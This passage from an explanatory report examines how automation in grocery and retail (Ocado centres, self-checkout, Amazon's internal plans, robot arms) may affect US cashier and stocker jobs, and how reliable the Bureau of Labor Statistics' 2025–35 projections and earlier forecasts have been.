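Other retailers are still building automated centres. Ocado and the retailer Lotte opened their first centre in South Korea in August 2026 (Peachey, 2026, *Ocado and Lotte launch automated fulfilment centre in South Korea*). In July, Ocado Group (2026) announced a large centre for an unnamed European retailer, which will move its existing online orders there. This reduces the risk of an empty building, but Ocado expects the centre to open at just over half of its capacity, so the fixed cost per order will at first be nearly twice as high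 as at full capacity. Investors doubt that Ocado's technology business will earn the returns it once promised, according to Retail Gazette's *Ocado faces investor pressure as tech growth dream falters* (2026).

#### What this means for pickers

Picking online orders in shops takes more workers than picking them in an automated centre. In a hypothetical example with 40,000 orders a week, shops use 20,000 picking hours and the automated centre uses 8,000. Moving those orders from the centre to shops would add 12,000 hours a week, or 300 full-time jobs. Kroger's closures of automated centres led to more than 1,000 layoffs, according to USA Today figures cited by Total Retail, but they could still increase the total demand for pickers.

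Kroger need not employ those pickers itself. Its delivery partners include Instacart, whose shoppers pick and deliver groceries and mostly work as independent contractors. The official employer survey does not count the self-employed, so when picking work moves from Kroger employees to Instacart contractors, the people doing it are no longer counted among stockers and order fillers.

Robot arms could reduce the demand for human pickers. The European centre that Ocado announced in July will have arms that pick goods directly from the storage grid. If arms picked half the items in the hypothetical centre, human picking time would fall from 12 minutes an order to about six. Picking would then take no more paid time than the cashier work it replaces, so any extra jobs from online groceries would have to come from packing, maintenance and delivery.

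## What do the forecasts to 2035 say, and how good were earlier ones?

The US government expects about 200,000 fewer cashiers in 2035 than in 2025, and about 250,000 more stockers and order fillers. These figures come from the August 2026 round of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten-year projections, which are published every year. The table combines the bureau's *Occupations with the largest job declines* with its occupational profiles.

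| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Projected jobs in 2035 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 3,106,300 | 2,905,700 | −200,600 (−6.5%) |
| Stockers and order fillers | 2,804,300 | 3,055,000 | +250,700 (+9%) |
| Hand packers and packagers | 555,500 | 528,000 | −27,500 (−5%) |
| Hand laborers and freight movers | 2,940,300 | 2,991,900 | +51,600 (+2%) |
| All US jobs | 170,280,800 | 176,198,500 | +5,917,600 (+3.5%) |

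No occupation has a larger projected loss than cashiers in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026). Even so, the bureau expects cashiers, stockers and hand packers together to gain 22,600 jobs, because it expects online orders to create more picking jobs than are lost at the tills. It projects a loss of 27,500 jobs for hand packers and the same loss for retail trade as a whole, while transportation and warehousing grows by 3.1 percent.

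### How the bureau makes a projection

The Bureau of Labor Statistics first projects the size of the labour force and the economy. It then estimates how much each industry will produce and how many workers that output will require, according to its *Employment Projections*. Finally, it divides each industry's workers among occupations using a table of staffing patterns, which the bureau says come mainly from the employer survey.

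Suppose supermarkets have 1,000,000 employees, of whom 30 percent are cashiers. If the bureau projects that supermarket employment will grow by 2 percent and that the cashiers' share will fall to 27 percent, it forecasts 275,400 cashiers, a loss of 24,600. With the same growth and the share left at 30 percent, it would forecast a gain of 6,000. Whether the bureau forecasts a gain or a loss therefore depends on its judgement about how much the cashiers' share will change.

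The actual projection for cashiers also rests mostly on such judgements. If cashier numbers followed retail employment, which the bureau expects to fall by 0.2 percent, about 6,000 jobs would be lost. The other 195,000 or so losses have to come from cashiers making up a smaller share of each industry's workers, or from the decline of industries that employ many cashiers.

### Why it is cautious about new technology

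The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will keep changing at its past pace, and its *Employment Projections* (2025) gives two reasons. The method extends historical relationships into the future, so it would probably fail if technology advanced much faster than before. The bureau also has no data showing how AI will affect productivity in one industry compared with another. If AI raised productivity equally everywhere, the method would project more output and the same number of jobs.

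Analysts adjust the staffing patterns for individual technologies, but usually only when they have convincing evidence of a lasting change. Self-checkout easily meets that standard because shops have used it for two decades, while a picking arm used in a handful of warehouses probably does not. The Bureau of Labor Statistics defends this caution by noting that technology has usually displaced workers more slowly than technologists expected.

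The bureau also assumes that the economy will be at full employment in 2035, so in its projections, people who don't work as cashiers mostly work somewhere else. The projections can be used to estimate which jobs Americans will have, but not whether automation will leave some of them unemployed.

### Why did the projected loss of cashiers shrink?

The projected loss has shrunk in each of the last two rounds. The 2023–33 figure comes from the website New Bearings, and the 2024 cashier count comes from a republished copy of Bureau of Labor Statistics data.

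| Round | Cashiers at the start | Projected loss | Cashiers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–33 | about 3.3 million | 353,100 (11%) | about 2.9 million |
| 2024–34 | 3,157,200 | about 314,000 (9.9%) | about 2,843,000 |
| 2025–35 | 3,106,300 | 200,600 (6.5%) | 2,905,700 |

In all three rounds, the bureau projected between 2.8 and 2.9 million cashiers at the end of the forecast period. The remaining projected loss is smaller largely because some of the decline has already happened.

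Between the last two rounds, the projected loss shrank by about 113,000. About 51,000 of that came from a lower starting count and the remaining 62,000 from a higher end point. The bureau has not said why it raised the end point, but the change may be linked to its earlier forecast for petrol stations. In the 2024–34 round, it expected retail to lose 181,900 jobs, about 75 percent of them at petrol stations, because electric cars would reduce demand for fuel. A year later, it expected retail to lose only 27,500.

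That earlier forecast implied a loss of about 136,000 petrol station jobs. If cashiers held 60 percent of them, the loss would include about 82,000 cashier jobs, more than enough to explain the higher end point. Federal tax credits for buyers of electric cars ended in September 2025, and the bureau assumes that existing laws will continue, so it may now expect petrol cars to stay on the road longer. This is a guess that could be checked against the bureau's detailed figures by industry.

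The bureau has given little sign that it now thinks self-checkout matters less. It called self-checkout the main reason for the decline in its 2024–34 projections, and its current profile of cashiers still lists it first, ahead of online sales.

The bureau's newest forecast is a loss of 200,600 cashier jobs over ten years, or about 20,000 a year. The employer survey shows a loss of about 69,000 a year between 2022 and 2025, so the forecast implies that the decline will slow by more than two-thirds. If the recent pace continued, the country would have about 2.4 million cashiers in 2035. It may well not continue, because much of the recent fall came from general merchandise shops, which have already cut a third of their cashiers since 2019.

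### Most of the loss can come through people leaving

Although cashier employment is shrinking, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 521,300 openings a year, all of them to replace people who change occupation or leave the labour force.

The bureau calculates openings by adding the change in employment, which is negative for cashiers, to the number of people leaving an occupation. So about 541,000 cashiers leave each year, and employers leave 20,000 of those jobs, or one in 27, unfilled.

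A national average doesn't show job losses at individual shops. When a supermarket closes, everyone there loses their job at once, even if there are many vacancies elsewhere.

Openings are also a poor measure of an occupation's prospects. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 904,200 openings a year for hand laborers and material movers, the group that includes stockers and order fillers. Only about 29,000 of those, or about 3 percent, come from growth.

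### How earlier projections turned out

The clearest test of the bureau's forecasts is its projection for 2014–24, because that decade has ended. The bureau expected the number of cashiers to grow by 2 percent. The number had grown by about 7 percent by 2018, but in 2024 it was about 7 percent below its 2014 level. The forecast was therefore about 9 percentage points too high, although it had looked too low after four years.

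The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes no pandemics in its projections, which explains part of the forecast error. But cashier numbers also kept falling after shops reopened.

When the Bureau of Labor Statistics evaluates its own projections, it uses measures such as the average size of its errors, regardless of direction. It also compares its forecasts with naive models, which are simple rules such as assuming that nothing will change. For cashiers, assuming no change from 2014 would have overestimated the 2024 count by about 8 percent, while the bureau's forecast overestimated it by about 10 percent. The bureau projects more than 800 occupations, so this one result is far too little to judge its overall accuracy.

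The more recent forecast rounds allow only early checks. The table compares the starting figures for the 2023–33 round, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the most job growth*, with the 2025 counts.

| Occupation and round | Projected change over ten years | Change by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockers and order fillers, 2023–33 | +168,600 | −60,400 |
| Hand laborers and freight movers, 2023–33 | +125,700 | −64,500 |
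| Cashiers, 2024–34 | about −314,000 | −50,900 |

In a single year, cashier employment fell by about a sixth of the loss forecast for the full ten years. Employment of stockers and freight movers has so far moved in the opposite direction to the forecast. These changes are small, and the survey pools three years of answers. The 2014–24 example also shows that the first few years can prove little about a forecast's accuracy.

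The bureau cut its projected employment for freight movers by about 139,000 jobs. It hardly changed the projection for stockers and order fillers, which went from 3,033,300 jobs in 2033 to 3,055,000 in 2035. Because the number of stockers and order fillers had fallen in the meantime, the occupation now has to grow faster to reach the projected level. The projected gain rose from 168,600 to 250,700 jobs, and most of that increase comes from the lower starting point.

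The bureau advises readers to focus on the direction and relative size of its projections rather than the exact numbers. It has been right about the direction for cashiers since 2018, but the growth it forecasts for stockers and order fillers has not resumed.

### Predictions from outside the government

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne gave cashiers a 97 percent probability of computerisation. They and a group of machine-learning specialists judged whether each of 70 occupations could be automated. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements and on official descriptions of how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each job required, and applied it to 702 occupations.

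The 97 percent was Frey and Osborne's estimate of how likely it was that computers could do cashiers' work, perhaps within a decade or two. Many readers mistook it for a forecast that nearly all cashier jobs would disappear. That forecast would have been badly wrong, because there were about 3.3 million cashiers in 2011 and 3.1 million in 2025.

It is more accurate as an estimate of what technology could do, since customers now do perhaps 43 percent of the scanning and payment work in shops with self-checkout. But a single score for a whole occupation can't show that a job has lost some tasks and kept others.

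The World Economic Forum instead asks employers what they expect. *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* surveyed more than 1,000 large employers around the world about their plans up to 2030. Cashiers and ticket clerks were among the occupations with the largest expected job losses. The Forum's researchers convert the answers into numbers of jobs using international employment statistics.

The survey measures what managers at big companies intend to do, and it covers few small shops. A manager may know the budget for new machines but not how many customers a competitor will win. The survey is a useful sign that large retailers still want fewer cashiers, but the size of the expected job loss depends on the assumption that other employers will do what the surveyed companies plan.

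### Amazon's internal plans

Companies know more than statisticians about the machines they intend to buy. In October 2025 the New York Times published the contents of internal Amazon strategy documents. The documents included plans to avoid hiring more than 160,000 US workers by 2027, according to Nusca, and to eventually automate about 75 percent of operations, according to Fortune. Amazon hoped to avoid more than 600,000 hires by 2033 while selling about twice as many products, Weatherbed reported for The Verge.

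These are jobs that Amazon would not create, so nobody would have to leave. If Amazon doubled its sales by 2033 with its current 1.2 million US employees, instead of the 1.8 million it would otherwise need, each product sold would take half as much staff as today. Part of that saving would come from growth itself, because even 1.8 million employees would be only 50% more than today for twice the sales.

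The documents also estimate a saving of about 30 cents per item by 2027. That is 1.5 percent of the price of a $20 product, close to the price cuts that followed barcode scanners and unstaffed petrol stations. A saving that small probably wouldn't increase sales enough to replace the jobs.

Amazon disputed the conclusions. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the documents seemed to reflect one team's view and did not represent the company's overall hiring strategy. The spokesperson also noted that Amazon planned to hire 250,000 people for that year's holidays. Udit Madan, Amazon's head of worldwide operations, said the company had a record of investing the savings from automation in new roles, such as jobs at its new rural delivery hubs. Neither reply included a different figure for how many people Amazon expects to employ.

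#### Project Tetromino

A later plan concerns delivery stations, which GeekWire reports are still mostly manual, with workers sorting parcels by hand and bagging them for drivers. *Amazon eyes ‘fully automated’ delivery stations* (Bishop, 2026) describes an internal planning document, obtained by Business Insider, for a programme called Project Tetromino. The programme could use equipment from Boxbot, a start-up whose storage trays put parcels in the right order for loading.

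According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is developing fully automated last-mile delivery stations* (2026), Amazon would spend $103 million on a pilot site in 2028, build five more in 2029 at about $85 million each, and add ten in 2030. The automated stations would process parcels about 2.5 times as fast as current ones.

Sixteen sites would be less than 1 percent of Amazon's roughly 2,300 facilities, so the programme could hardly affect national employment before the 2030s. Cost is also a limit, because if an employee costs $50,000 a year, an $85 million site has to operate with 170 fewer employees to pay for itself in ten years. That could be feasible if Amazon builds the site instead of two or three ordinary stations with 200 workers each, which would also save the cost of building those. The investment would make no sense at a station with little traffic.

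#### Do companies carry out their plans?

Retailers have a mixed record of carrying out their automation plans. Walmart has roughly kept to its schedules for electronic shelf labels and automated deliveries. But Amazon's cashierless shops and Blue Jay robot, Walmart's shelf-scanning robots and Kroger's automated grocery centres fell far short of what the companies had announced.

Most of the abandoned machines did work that employees could do cheaply alongside other tasks. That is a reason to take plans to automate sorting and carrying more seriously than plans to replace everyone in a building. Mohammed Khan, a senior manager at Amazon's Tracy warehouse, said he couldn't predict whether robots would eventually replace warehouse jobs, including his own (IBTimes UK, *‘Who Knows?’*, 2026).

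The 600,000 hires Amazon expects to avoid are more than twice the bureau's projected national gain in stockers and order fillers, but the two forecasts don't directly contradict each other. The bureau expects employment in transportation and warehousing to grow by 3.1 percent in ten years, so it already assumes that parcel volume will grow much faster than staff. Amazon's documents suggest that the gap could be wider than that.

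### What could break the official forecast

#### Reliable picking arms

The forecast for stockers and order fillers is the most vulnerable to automation, because it depends on people still picking online orders. Warehousing and storage companies employed about 452,000 of these workers in 2023. If robot arms did half their work, about 226,000 jobs would be lost, equal to 90 percent of the projected national gain, even if no shop used the arms.

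Picking jobs in shops are safer for now. Robot arms work best at a fixed station in a building designed for them, and when Kroger closed automated warehouses, it moved work to people in store aisles.

#### Humanoid robots

A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a person, so in principle it could work in existing aisles, use the same ladders and lift goods to the same shelves. Amazon is testing two-legged robots such as Agility Robotics' Digit, according to Weatherbed. Amazon first tried Digit on moving empty containers, which all have the same shape.

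Wheeled robots can already get around most warehouses, so legs add little there. Shelf stockers mainly place many different products by hand, and a humanoid robot has the same difficulties with this as any other robot arm. Humanoids would therefore affect shops only once they could grasp products reliably, but they could then spread quickly because shops would not need rebuilding.

Whether a shelf-stocking robot saves money depends largely on its speed. In a hypothetical example, a robot costs $100,000 plus $15,000 a year to maintain, and works 16 hours a day for 350 days a year. If it stocks shelves half as fast as a person, it does 2,800 hours of human work a year, worth about $50,000 at the median stocker's wage, and pays for itself in under three years. At a quarter of human speed, it would take about ten years to pay for itself and would probably wear out first. Any time employees spend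 helping it when it fails makes the payback period longer.

#### Camera checkout

Cameras that recognise goods could threaten cashiers whom self-checkout has barely affected, especially the 589,000 at petrol stations. In a shop with one employee per shift, cameras would reduce staff hours only if the shop ran unstaffed, so theft, age checks and local staffing laws matter as much as camera accuracy. Amazon has closed its own cashierless shops, which suggests that the threat is not imminent, although small unattended shops keep opening.

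#### More staffing laws

Laws on self-checkout could offset some of the projected loss of cashier jobs. The bureau assumes that current laws will not change, and those laws cover only one small state and a few Californian cities, too few places to affect the national total. If 40,000 supermarkets across the country each had to add 75 checkout hours a week, as in the earlier example of a shop that closes its machines and reopens its tills, they would need 3 million more hours a week. That equals 120,000 jobs of 25 hours, or about 60 percent of the projected loss. The effect would be smaller if owners took the hours from other departments or opened fewer shops.

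#### A faster pace of change

The assumption that technology will change at its past pace could also be wrong overall. The bureau acknowledged this possibility in August 2026 by publishing new categories that compare occupations by their theoretical and observed exposure to AI. Software can spread through offices in months, but a retailer has to buy, install and maintain checkouts or robots at every site. Orders for the machines therefore have to rise before the jobs fall, which gives forecasters some warning.
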